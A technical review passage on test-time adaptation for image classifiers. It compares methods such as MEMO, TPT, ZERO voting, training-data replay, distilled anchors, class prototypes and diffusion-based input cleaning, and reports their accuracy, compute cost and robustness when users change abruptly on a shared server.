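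On smaller images, MEMO's update contributed little beyond averaging. The error on CIFAR-10-C was 22.5% without adaptation, 19.9% with averaging and 19.6% with MEMO. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, averaging and MEMO both lowered the error from 9.2% to 7.3%.

These gains came with much slower predictions. With 64 copies, MEMO took 0.97 seconds per image on a machine with one graphics card, compared with 0.03 seconds for single-image statistics. At that speed, a service with 100 requests per second would need about 97 such machines. Using four copies cut the time to 0.10 seconds and kept a good part of the benefit. With 64 copies, most of the time went into making the copies one after another on ordinary processors, so making them in parallel would be faster.

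The update also gives every image its own version of the weights, so even with faster processors, a server can't compute the final predictions for 64 users as one ordinary batch. Adapting only when predictions are uncertain would save computation, but when Zhang and colleagues skipped images whose average prediction had less than half the maximum entropy, results on their validation images became slightly worse.

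### When the copies mislead the model

The model can make the same mistake on every copy, so agreement between its predictions does not show that they are correct. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to "wolf" on every copy of a husky photo. The predictions already agree, so the step only makes the model more certain of "wolf". If the predictions on two of three copies are wrong, as the first two might be in the example above, the step pulls the correct one towards the error.

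Alterations can also change the correct answer. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, and a tight crop can cut the dog out of a picture of a dog in a park. Even alterations that preserve the answer may suit some shifts and not others. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, MEMO reduced the error on images with JPEG compression from 28.3% to 21.7%, but it raised the error on images with defocus blur from 24.1% to 26.4%. Plain averaging did even worse on the blurred images, at 28.3%. AugMix may blur these images further because it superimposes several versions of each picture. The results therefore depend on the user's own camera, but other users' cameras don't affect them.

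*Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024) reports a more striking case, in which CLIP classified satellite photographs and copies made by random cropping and mirroring. CLIP was right on 42.0% of the originals but only 35.2% of the copies it was most confident about. For one picture of a forest, its three most confident predictions on the copies were all "highway or road", with probabilities between 0.73 and 0.76.

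The reset limits such damage to a single image, and MEMO needs it. When Zhang and colleagues kept the updates from one image to the next in preliminary experiments, the model tended to collapse. MEMO's loss permits this, as Tent's does. To prevent this, they suggest updating only the normalization layers or penalizing distance from the source model, as some online methods do.

### Learning the consistency loss in advance

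MEMO assumes that lowering its loss also makes the model more accurate. For a small step this depends on the angle between two gradients. If $g_{\text{main}}$ is the gradient of the classification loss, which requires labels, and $g_{\text{cons}}$ is the gradient of the consistency loss, then a step on the consistency loss changes the classification loss by approximately

$$-\eta\; g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{cons}}.$$

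The step helps if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and hurts if they point in opposite directions. Computing $g_{\text{main}}$ requires labels, which are available during training but not at test time.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, published in 2023, used this to shape the loss before deployment. Their network computes a feature vector $z$ for an image and a second vector $z'$ for an altered version, which it makes by changing the statistics of its intermediate activations. The consistency loss is

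$$L_{\text{cons}} = \lVert f_w(z - z') \rVert,$$

where $f_w$ is a small network that decides how much each kind of difference counts. Training alternates between two tasks. One improves the classifier on labelled images, and the other adjusts $w$ to bring the normalized gradients of the two losses closer together:

$$\min_w\; \lVert \hat{g}_{\text{main}} - \hat{g}_{\text{cons}} \rVert.$$

At test time, the system inserts small new layers after each of the network's four blocks and trains only these layers, using $L_{\text{cons}}$.

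On DomainBed, a collection of five datasets where the test domain is missing from the training data, this method averaged 60.2% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training and 59.7% for the best of the 20 other methods. The method gained 4.0 points on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but lost 0.4 points on DomainNet, the largest of the five datasets.

The method has three drawbacks for a shared server. It changes how the model is trained, so an operator can't add it to a finished classifier. Chen and colleagues also kept the updates from one batch to the next, so the method is no longer immune to abrupt changes between users. Resetting the new layers after each input would restore that immunity but discard what the layers had learned from earlier inputs. Finally, training aligns the gradients only on the training domains, so they may not agree on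 photos from a user unlike anyone in the training data.

### Tuning the prompt of a vision-language model

From 2022 onwards, much of the work on single inputs moved to CLIP. This model has one network that turns an image into a vector $v$ and another that turns a text into a vector. To classify an image, the system writes a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and compares the resulting vectors $w_c$ with the image:

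$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, w_c)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(v, w_k)/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match.

Test-time prompt tuning, or TPT, applies MEMO's loss to this model but keeps both networks unchanged and adjusts only the vectors that represent the words "a photo of a", 2,048 numbers in total. For each image, TPT takes the original and 63 random crops, some of them mirrored. It keeps the six copies whose predictions have the lowest entropy, because many crops miss the object. It averages the predictions for these six, takes one gradient step on the entropy of the average, classifies the original image with the adjusted prompt, and then restores the original vectors.

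In tests by Farina and colleagues, TPT raised CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet and four of its variants from 59.1% to 62.4%, with the largest gain on ImageNet-A, from 47.9% to 54.8%. Other methods use the same approach but train different parameters. *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2024) adds small low-rank matrices to the network instead of tuning the prompt, and gives some copies more weight in the loss. It reports an average accuracy of 54.0% on shifted datasets, 6.2 points above CLIP and 3.3 above TPT.

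Prompt tuning needs its reset as much as MEMO does. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, TPT's accuracy fell further the longer it ran between resets. Without resets, it started well but dropped below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%, even though TPT adjusts only 2,048 numbers and leaves the model's hundreds of millions of parameters fixed.

### Voting without an update

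An objection to all these methods is that their gains come from the augmented copies and the gradient step adds little. Farina and colleagues compared the top class in the copies' averaged prediction before and after TPT's gradient step. It stayed the same for 95.7% of ImageNet images and for between 91.2% and 96.8% of images in each of the four variants. Among the 10% of ImageNet images with the most uncertain averaged predictions, it stayed the same for more than 82%.

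This would be expected from the gradient formulas, since the step strengthens whichever class already has the highest average probability. TPT's gain must then come mainly from moving the original image's prediction towards the copies' average prediction. In that case the system could simply use the average prediction.

Their method ZERO does so. It makes the same 64 copies, keeps the most confident ones, and counts one vote for each:

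$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[\,c = \arg\max_k p^{(i)}_k\,\big],$$

where $S$ is the set of copies it keeps. The name refers to setting the temperature $\tau$ to zero, which turns every prediction into a single choice with probability 1.

Voting on the label can work better than averaging the probabilities because cropping makes CLIP overconfident. On ImageNet, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 1.9 percentage points for whole images and 13.2 for the selected crops. Suppose CLIP is choosing between "husky" and "wolf", and three copies of a husky photo give "husky" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.02. The average is 0.37, so one overconfident crop changes the answer to "wolf", while a vote gives "husky" by two to one.

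ZERO scored 63.7% on ImageNet and its variants, 1.3 points more than TPT, and 59.6% on ImageNet-A, 4.8 points more. It took 0.06 seconds per image, compared with TPT's 0.57, and used 1.4 GB of memory, compared with 17.7. On ten datasets with finer distinctions, such as aircraft models and flower species, it was 0.6 points behind TPT, mostly because of the satellite photographs, where it scored 34.3% and TPT scored 42.9%. Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, independently reached a similar conclusion. Their method, MTA, searches for the point where the copies' feature vectors are most densely packed. It learns no prompt, and it outperformed the prompt-based methods.

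More recently, Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured how much each stage contributes to CLIP's gain on ImageNet-A by changing one stage at a time. Selecting the confident copies added 18.94 percentage points, the method of combining them added 2.13, and the gradient step subtracted 0.03. Selecting confident copies also weakens the gradient step, because these copies contribute least to the gradient. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ in the formulas above is 0.25 for an undecided copy and about 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99.

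*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* found that raising the number of steps from 1 to 20 lifted TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1%, although it took 15 times as long. This gain doesn't contradict the previous point, because TPT classifies the original image and further steps bring its prediction closer to that of the copies. In the same study, ZERO scored 56.1% on ImageNet-A with no steps.

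The objection is weaker against MEMO. With the transformer on ImageNet-C, averaging predictions over the copies raised the corruption error from 49.4 to 53.0, while MEMO lowered it to 40.6, so simple averaging can't explain the gain. Part of the gain came from the single-image statistics, which the averaging baseline lacked, but on their own they lowered the error by only 1.4 points. AugMix copies are probably harder to classify than the originals, which makes their averaged predictions less accurate but still leaves the copies useful for training. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that MEMO's training step didn't improve the averaged prediction in any of 54 configurations, but MEMO takes its final prediction from the original image rather than the copies.

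### Where voting helps

A standard argument for majority votes assumes independent errors. If each of $N$ copies is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ and there are two classes, the majority of an odd number of copies is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k}\,\epsilon^k (1-\epsilon)^{N-k}.$$

With 19 copies, the number ZERO keeps by default, voting lowers an individual error rate of 40% to 19% but raises one of 60% to 81%.

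Crops of one photo are far from independent, as Farina and colleagues acknowledge. They overlap, and they share whatever is wrong with the photo. If the difficulty is a cluttered background, some crops will leave it out. If the camera adds noise, every crop is noisy. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* shows this difference clearly. The figures are average accuracies:

| Method | Natural shifts | Fine distinctions | Image corruptions |
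|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adaptation | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPT | 59.9% | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| ZERO | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |
| MTA | 60.8% | 64.9% | 25.4% |
| TPS | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |

On corrupted images, TPT gained almost nothing and ZERO made results worse. Methods that adapt the normalization layers reached up to 35.0% on these images, but they learn from a stream of similar images, which a shared server doesn't have. So cropping and voting would help little in a service whose users differ mainly in camera quality.

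TPS partly answers the objection. It also takes a gradient step using the same kind of copies, but the step shifts the text vector $w_c$ of each class separately instead of changing the prompt words that all classes share. It beat voting in all three columns. The copies still mattered a great deal, since using more of them added 7.5 points and discarding the unreliable ones added 7.8, while gradient steps after the first added less than 0.8. A single update takes little compute and may be worthwhile if it changes the right parameters.

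More elaborate copies have not improved accuracy so far. DiffTPT generates additional copies with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It took 21 seconds per image and scored 50.9% on ImageNet-A, while TPT scored 52.1% using crops.

With some labelled examples, the operator can find out beforehand whether voting suits a kind of image. Across nine datasets, Farina and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between how much accuracy CLIP lost on the selected crops and how much ZERO gained over plain CLIP. Voting helped when CLIP was about as accurate on the crops as on the originals, but it lowered accuracy on pet photos, where CLIP was 2.1 points less accurate on the crops.

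### Choosing which copies to trust

If the choice of copies matters more than the update, the obvious next step is to improve that choice. Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that in 49% to 73% of all errors, depending on the dataset and network, the average of the chosen copies gives the wrong class although at least one of the 64 copies is right.

Low entropy was nearly useless as a guide on such images. Over all images, a correctly classified copy had lower entropy than a misclassified copy of the same image 79% of the time, but on the errors that a better choice could fix, the rate was 50%, no better than chance. To rule out a statistical artefact, they used half of the copies to identify these images and the other half to measure the rate. Choosing the most confident copies then gave 20.2% accuracy, compared with 17.2% for choosing at random and 84.0% for choosing with knowledge of the true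 labels. The last figure overstates what any real method could reach, because with dozens of copies, one may be classified correctly by luck.

Entropy depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which class they favor, so (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) rank as equally trustworthy. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore also considered how much of the original image each crop contains, which is known from the cropping step and doesn't depend on the model. Ranking copies by a mixture of entropy and crop size improved accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets, by 0.98 points on average. Part of this small gain may come from tuning, because they fitted two settings for their rule and none for the baseline. They also tested two explanations for why crop size helps and had to reject both.

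*Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) keeps the entropy filter but uses the confident copies' votes to select candidates, the $K$ classes with the most votes. A second stage then updates the model to calibrate it among these candidates. With $K = 1$, there is no second stage and the class with the most votes is the answer, so ZERO's procedure is a special case.

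Other recent methods compare predictions without using crops. The survey by Niu and colleagues describes several that compare a prediction from full information with one from partial information. SPA removes some of the image's frequency content, REM masks progressively more of the image, and EATA-C compares the full network with versions of itself that skip random layers. REM also requires predictions to be less certain for heavily masked images than for lightly masked ones, which discourages the model from being confident about everything. ZeroSiam compares two branches of the network instead of using an altered copy, and it lets the gradient flow through only one branch to guard against collapse.

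All of these signals are vulnerable to abrupt changes between users unless the system resets after each input. They also share a weakness with cropping. If a mask hides the one feature that distinguishes a husky from a wolf, the model should be less sure about the masked picture, and training it to make the same prediction with and without the mask can teach it to ignore that feature.

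## Using auxiliary data to steer adaptation

A consistency loss can't correct a mistake that the model makes on every copy of an input. In 2021, Wu and colleagues combined such a loss with auxiliary data, meaning data other than the current test inputs, such as stored training images or summaries of them. According to the abstract, their method PAD (prototypical training with auxiliary data) beat the previous best methods "by large margins" on standard tests and on a dataset they built with abrupt shifts. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't specify the auxiliary data, so evidence for the idea has to come from other methods.

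### How stored data hold a model in place

The two-class classifier that collapsed when user B took over from user A shows what auxiliary data can do. User A's camera lowered every score by 1, user B's raised every score by 1, and Tent adjusted a shift $\beta$. Suppose the system also keeps one labelled dog and one labelled cat from the training data, which score $2+\beta$ and $-2+\beta$. Training on their labels pushes $\beta$ by

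$$\big(1-\sigma(2+\beta)\big) - \sigma(-2+\beta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This push depends on the current value of $\beta$ but not on whose photos are arriving. At $\beta = 1$, the value reached after adapting to user A, it is −0.22. Tent's push at that point was +0.07, so the sum is negative and $\beta$ decreases instead of continuing to grow.

The stored pair also limits useful adaptation. User A needs $\beta = +1$ and user B needs −1, but if the stored pair has the same weight as the test images, $\beta$ settles at about +0.28 for A and −0.28 for B. With a quarter of that weight, it settles at ±0.66, and the model still recovers when B takes over from A. However, this lighter weight works only if it is used from the start. If A had already brought $\beta$ to +1 without the stored pair, $\beta$ would continue to rise even after the pair was added at this weight.

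At $\beta = 0$ the gradient from the stored pair is zero. Similarly, a real network that has already learned its training images gets almost no gradient from them, so replaying training data changes almost nothing if the system takes one step per image and then resets. Replay matters for systems that take several steps or keep their updates, which are also the systems that a change of user can harm.

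### Auxiliary tasks

An auxiliary task is a second problem that the network solves on the test image itself. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), the task is to recognize by how much the system has rotated the image. The system knows the right answer because it did the rotating. The network has shared early layers $\theta_e$ and then splits into one branch $\theta_m$ for the classes and another, $\theta_s$, for the rotation. Developers train all three parts together. At test time, the system adjusts only the shared layers,

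$$\theta_e^* = \arg\min_{\theta_e}\, \ell_s(x;\, \theta_e, \theta_s),$$

where $\ell_s$ is the rotation loss on augmented copies of the test image $x$. It classifies the image with $\theta_e^*$ and $\theta_m$, then discards $\theta_e^*$.

The reset protects the standard version from abrupt changes of user. An online version keeps its updates, and the rotation task doesn't stop the model from drifting, because its signal comes from the same user's image. Rotation is also a poor choice for satellite photographs, which have no natural upright position. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) has the network reconstruct hidden parts of the image instead. Xiao and Snoek warn that such tasks must be carefully designed and closely coupled with the main task to avoid overfitting. According to *NOTE*, good tasks for real test streams are very hard to design.

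The gains have not clearly justified the extra training. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (Su, Xu and Jia, 2022) lists an error of 14.3% for the rotation method on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 29.2% without adaptation. The rotation method needed several passes over the test data, while Tent reached the same error in one pass with an ordinary source model.

### Replaying training images

The heaviest form of auxiliary data is the training set itself. Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022), in *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, use two copies of the model. One learns from the test images, and the other, whose weights are a slow average of the first copy's weights, supplies the targets. With each test batch, the system also draws a random batch of labelled training images $(x^s, y^s)$ and adds the ordinary classification loss

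$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\sum_{c} y^s_c \log p_\theta(c \mid x^s).$$

Replay needs no preparation beyond storing the images, but every update has to process a second batch. The table gives the error on streams that run through 15 corruptions in turn:

| Training images stored | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 29.0% | 14.5% |
| 1% | 58.4% | 28.9% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 57.8% | 28.2% | 14.1% |
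| All | 57.9% | 27.6% | 13.9% |

Replaying 1% of ImageNet, about 12,800 photos, gives roughly three quarters of the benefit, but 1% of CIFAR-100 is only 500 photos, five per class, and gives almost none. Replay also makes it safer to learn more from each batch. Taking four steps instead of one lowered the error on ImageNet-C to 56.4%, whereas Döbler and colleagues note that extra steps usually make methods without source data worse.

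The stored images don't need labels. In *Test-Time Adaptation with Source Based Auxiliary Tasks*, Alfarra, Correia and colleagues (2025) began by applying Tent's entropy loss to clean images as well as test images. To see whether this helped, they took a step on the test batch and then one on the clean batch, and measured the test batch's entropy before and after the second step. The second step lowered that entropy further for noise, blur and snow.

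Their full method, DISTA, instead trains the model to reproduce the source model's predictions on the clean images:

$$L = \lambda_t\, H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)\big) - \lambda_s \sum_c p_{\theta_0}(c \mid x_s)\, \log p_\theta(c \mid x_s).$$

The weights $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_s$ are zero for images on which the model is too uncertain. When the model was reset to the source model before each ImageNet-C corruption, DISTA had an error of 50.4%, compared with 51.9% for EATA, the method it extends. DISTA's error rose to 51.1% when it stored only 500 images, and to 51.0% when it used true labels instead of the source model's predictions. Alfarra and colleagues suggest that copying the source model's predictions keeps the model's overall behaviour from drifting.

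The gain was about 6 points when the model kept its updates from one corruption to the next, compared with 1.5 points when it was reset for each corruption. This fits the idea that the clean images mainly limit the damage from earlier domains. But the clean images came from ImageNet's validation set, and ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the same photographs. A service would not have clean versions of its users' pictures, so the largest gains may be somewhat overstated. With 500 stored images, however, the overlap covers only 1% of the test photos.

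Alfarra and colleagues also tested clients that each had too few images to adapt alone. The clients adapted separately and averaged their weights. Adding the loss on clean images improved results by about 6 points over earlier methods in this setting, but every client then needs a copy of those images.

### Distilled images

Dataset distillation replaces the training set with a few synthetic images per class, chosen so that a model trained on them behaves as if it had seen the whole set. One way to make them, described by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation*, alternates between two steps. The first trains a copy of the model briefly on the synthetic images $S$. The second changes the pixels of those images so that the trained copy does better on real training data $D$:

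$$\theta' = \theta - a\,\nabla_\theta L(S;\theta), \qquad S \leftarrow S - b\,\nabla_S L(D;\theta'),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are step sizes. The work happens once, before deployment.

*Distill Once, Adapt Life-Long* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds such images to existing methods. It stores each one as an anchor, together with its features and the source model's prediction. For every test image, the system finds the anchor with the most similar features. It then trains the model to preserve the stored prediction for that anchor, to predict consistently on a blend of the anchor and the test image, and to keep the features of the anchors and test images close. After each update, it also moves layers back towards their source weights if the update seems to have harmed performance on the anchors.

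With ten synthetic images per class, the error on ImageNet-C fell from 59.8% to 57.4% for the method of Döbler and colleagues, from 58.0% to 56.6% for EATA and from 54.5% to 53.6% for ROID. For ROID, training on the anchors with the losses alone lowered the error to 54.0%, and pulling layers back accounted for the other 0.4 points.

The anchors take up 1.55 GB for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about as much as 10,000 uncompressed photographs at the network's input size. They save little space compared with replaying 1% of the real training images, but they seem to contain more useful information per image. With just one synthetic image per class, the method of Döbler and colleagues had an error of 57.9%, the same as with replaying the entire training set, although the two systems differ in more than their stored images. For EATA, one image per class lowered the error by only 0.2 points.

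On the long stream, where one corruption gradually gives way to the next, anchors raised ROID's average accuracy from 33.6% to 34.7%. In most of Jang and colleagues' tests, the domains change either slowly or only 14 times. They list abrupt shifts as a topic for future work.

### Class prototypes

A prototype reduces a whole class to one vector. *Mitigating the Bias in the Model for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) computes it by averaging the source model's features $f_{\theta_0}$ over the $N_c$ training images of class $c$, using up to 100,000 images in all:

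$$P_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} f_{\theta_0}(x_i^s).$$

At test time, the system assigns each sufficiently reliable image a provisional class $\hat{y}$ and adds the loss

$$L_{\text{proto}} = \lVert f_\theta(x) - P_{\hat{y}} \rVert^2,$$

which pulls the image's features towards the prototype of that class. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the prototypes take up about 8 MB, and preparing them takes one pass through the data without any training.

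Prototypes give a weaker guarantee than replay because the choice of prototype depends on the user, even though the prototypes' positions don't. If the model mistakes a husky for a wolf, the loss pulls the husky's features towards the wolf prototype. In the dog and cat example, user B's camera therefore determines which label the stored information supports.

Wang, Dong and colleagues also object that the model's features change as it adapts, while the prototypes still describe the features of the source model. They therefore store synthetic images and pass them through the current model at every step to compute fresh prototypes. To weight the test images, they fit several plausible versions of the final layer to the prototypes, average their predictions, and give less weight to images for which the average is uncertain.

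On CIFAR-10-C, fresh prototypes lowered the error from 16.7% to 14.5%, and the weights lowered it further to 13.9%. On ImageNet-C, the error fell from 60.2% to 59.6% and then to 58.4%. The baseline is the method of Döbler and colleagues without replay, but they had reported lower errors for it, 14.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 59.8% on ImageNet-C. Measured against those figures, the total improvement is 0.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.4 points on ImageNet-C. Replaying real training images had already achieved 13.9% and 57.9%, respectively.

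Press and colleagues linked Tent's later loss of accuracy to drifting features, so it isn't obvious that a prototype should move with the model. A fixed prototype pulls the features back to where they were, while one recomputed from the current model moves with any drift. Recomputed prototypes therefore need the additional loss that Wang, Dong and colleagues include, which penalizes the final layer for misclassifying the prototypes.

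When training data are unavailable, the final layer's weights can serve as prototypes. The layer has one weight vector per class and predicts the class whose vector best matches the image's features. *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) starts with these vectors and adds each test image's features to the collection for its predicted class. It keeps the entries with the most confident predictions and uses each class's average to classify new images. The method takes no gradient steps and adds almost no computation. With a ResNet-50, it raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points over four datasets.

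Since the rest of the network never changes, errors can't spread into its features. But the average for "dog", which began as information from training, consists largely of other users' dogs after enough test images. It can also favour the users the model was most confident about.

### Stored feature statistics

Su, Xu and Jia keep the spread of each class as well as its centre. They describe the training features of class $k$ by a mean $\mu_{s,k}$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_{s,k}$, estimate the same quantities for the test images that the model assigns to that class, and minimize the divergence between the two normal distributions:

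$$L = \sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_{s,k}, \Sigma_{s,k})\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(\mu_{t,k}, \Sigma_{t,k})\big).$$

A similar term compares the features of all classes together. When it estimates the classes, the method leaves out images whose provisional labels look unreliable, but it includes them in the overall comparison. In one pass over the test data, its error was 10.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 50.1% on ImageNet-C, compared with 14.3% and 56.9% for Tent.

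Preparation again takes only one pass over the training data. Storage depends on how much detail the statistics retain. With 2,048 features, a full covariance matrix has about 4.2 million entries and takes up 17 MB. One matrix per class would take up 170 MB for CIFAR-10 but about 17 GB for ImageNet, far more than the distilled images. At ImageNet's scale, a provider would want to simplify the matrices or share them between classes.

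These statistics have a particular weakness on mixed streams, because the system has to estimate the test side from many users. Suppose one feature of a class has mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data, and users A and B shift its mean to +2 and −2, as in the normalization example. For A alone the divergence is 2. For an equal mixture, with mean 0 and variance 5, it is

$$\ln\sqrt{5} + \frac{1}{2\cdot 5} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.40.$$

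The mixture looks much closer to the training data than either user's data does, even though each image is as far from the training data as before. The gradient no longer moves the mean, so neither user gets the correction they need.

### Moving the input instead of the model

A generative model can also carry information from the training data. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, train a diffusion model on the source images. At test time, their method, DDA, uses this model to make each input look more like those images, and the classifier doesn't change.

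The system first adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the input $x_0$,

$$x_N = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_N}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_N}\,\epsilon,$$

where a smaller $\bar\alpha_N$ means more noise. It then removes the noise in $N$ steps. Because the diffusion model has learned to remove noise from training images, the result tends to resemble one. With too much noise, the dog may come back as something else, and with too little, the original corruption remains. DDA therefore corrects every step so that the coarse structure of the emerging image $\hat{x}_0$ stays close to that of the input:

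$$x_{t-1} = \hat{x}_{t-1} - w\,\nabla_{x_t} \lVert \phi(x_0) - \phi(\hat{x}_0) \rVert.$$

Here $\phi$ blurs away fine detail and $w$ sets the strength of the correction. The system then averages the classifier's predictions for the original and the cleaned image. Without this average, accuracy dropped sharply on foggy and low-contrast images, which the diffusion model handles badly.

DDA treats every input separately, so neither the order of the requests nor the other images in a batch can affect it. Gao and colleagues compared it with Tent on shuffled images from all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, in batches of 64. The figures are accuracies:

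| Network | No adaptation | MEMO | DDA | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 3.9% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 29.5% | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 37.8% | 44.2% | 51.9% |

DDA and MEMO were the only good choices for the ResNet, which uses batch normalization. Tent did better than DDA with the two newer networks, which use layer normalization, even on this mixed stream. But Tent's accuracy with ConvNeXt-T fell to 0.3% when images arrived one at a time, and to 1.6% when they arrived in class order. DDA's advantage with these networks is that its result doesn't depend on the order of the images or how many arrive at once.

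DDA took 13.5 seconds per image on one graphics card, so a service handling 100 requests per second would need about 1,350 cards. A faster sampling method cut the time to 2.4 seconds, which would still require 240 cards, and lowered the ResNet's accuracy to 27.0%. The provider also has to train the generator, which is a much larger job than averaging features.

### The dispute over source data

Many researchers require adaptation to be source-free, which excludes auxiliary data by definition. A source-free method may use the trained model and the test inputs, but nothing else from training. The usual reason is that the training data may be private, under licence or too large to ship with the model.

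This reason is weaker for a cloud service than for a phone or a hospital that bought its model from someone else. A provider that trained its own classifier usually still has the training data, and 1.55 GB is very little on a server. A provider that runs someone else's model may not have it, but Alfarra and colleagues point out that unlabelled substitutes are often cheap to collect. For example, a car maker could store some pictures taken in clear weather.

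Summaries reveal less than the images themselves, but they can still compromise privacy. Su, Xu and Jia state that their statistics cause no privacy leakage. This is plausible when a class has thousands of images, but the mean of a class with only one image is exactly that image's feature vector. Synthetic images can also come to resemble real ones, and Wang, Dong and colleagues describe optional constraints to discourage this.

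The complaint about unequal comparisons is stronger. Su, Xu and Jia criticized the field for comparing methods under different conditions, and proposed sorting them by whether they alter the original training and whether they pass over the test data more than once. Their scheme has no separate category for methods that use stored source statistics, so it puts their own method in the same category as Tent. They also ran their method without the statistics, using the final layer's weights as class centres. The error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 10.9% to 13.7%, which means that about five sixths of the method's advantage over Tent had come from the stored statistics.

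The label "source-free" is also unreliable. Döbler and colleagues apply it to one version of their method because it replays no images, yet that version uses prototypes from the training set and a warm-up on 50,000 training images. Wang, Dong and colleagues say that they access no source data during adaptation, though their method relies on images distilled from all of it. Both statements are correct about what happens after deployment, but a provider choosing a method also needs to know what it must prepare beforehand. A fair test would give competing methods the same stored information.

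### When the stored data resemble no current user

Auxiliary data reflect what the model saw in training, which may differ greatly from what its current users give it. In the results of Döbler and colleagues, replay helped most on images close to ordinary photographs. It lowered the error on brightened images from 42.9% to 38.2%, and on foggy ones from 50.4% to 46.1%. Without replay, the adapted model did worse on brightened images than the source model, whose error was 41.3%. On the three kinds of noise, replay raised the average error slightly, from 73.6% to 73.9%. The noisy images came first in the stream, before the model had much time to forget, so distance from the training data only partly explains the difference.

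Jang and colleagues tested the match directly by pairing test images with different anchors. These are the errors on ImageNet-C:

| Base method | No anchors | Nearest anchor | Random anchor | Farthest anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 58.0% | 56.6% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Döbler and colleagues | 59.8% | 57.4% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| ROID | 54.5% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.0% |

For two of the three methods, badly matched anchors were worse than none. ROID still improved a little, possibly because it already has other safeguards against drift. The bad matches in the experiment were deliberate, but a user with unusual pictures could also get one, because the system always selects the nearest anchor, however far away it is. It would be sensible for the system to ignore anchors below a minimum similarity, though this could leave the most unusual users without any protection.

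Diffusion can fail in a similar way, since it moves unfamiliar pictures towards familiar ones. On ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, DDA raised the ResNet's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but lowered ConvNeXt-T's from 47.2% to 46.3%. Gao and colleagues also warn that the generator may impose biases from its training data and remove important attributes of the input. However, an operator can inspect the altered picture more easily than altered weights.

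Another option is to choose the auxiliary data after seeing the user's images. *Train/Test-Time Adaptation with Retrieval* (2023) searches a large pool of unlabelled images for ones that suit the target data and adapts the model on those too. On DomainNet-126, a collection of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, retrieval helped most when there were few target images, so it may suit a service whose users send only a few pictures each. However, the retrieved images depend on the user, so if the system keeps the resulting updates, the auxiliary data no longer protect the next user from the effects of adapting to the previous one.

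## Keeping separate parameters or memories for different users

Auxiliary data pull one shared model back towards its training. A system can instead let adaptation go further and keep the results apart. It stores several adapted states, chooses one for each input and updates only that one:

$$\hat{y} = F(x;\, \theta_0 + \delta_k), \qquad k = r(x),$$

where $\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_K$ are the stored changes to the source weights $\theta_0$ and $r$ is the rule that picks one. In the dog and cat example, user A needed a shift of +1 and user B a shift of −1. With a slot for each, both get the right correction, and a jump from A to B does no harm as long as $r$ sends B's photos to B's slot.

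An early method, from *Test-time Adaptation in the Dynamic World with Compound Domain Knowledge Management* (2022), keeps several sets of batch-normalization layers, estimates which domain an incoming image belongs to, and updates the matching set.

### How far the corrections for different domains agree

Fan and colleagues tested whether separate states are worth having by running Tent on each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions separately, always starting from the same vision transformer. For each corruption, they subtracted the original parameters from the adapted ones to get a direction of change. The average cosine similarity between two such directions was 0.69, but the similarity between fog and other corruptions could be close to zero.

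Fan and colleagues take this as evidence against a single shared update. But a similarity of 0.69 also means the corrections have a lot in common. If every pair among 15 directions has this similarity, their average has a similarity of 0.84 to each of them, so a shared update should still help most images.

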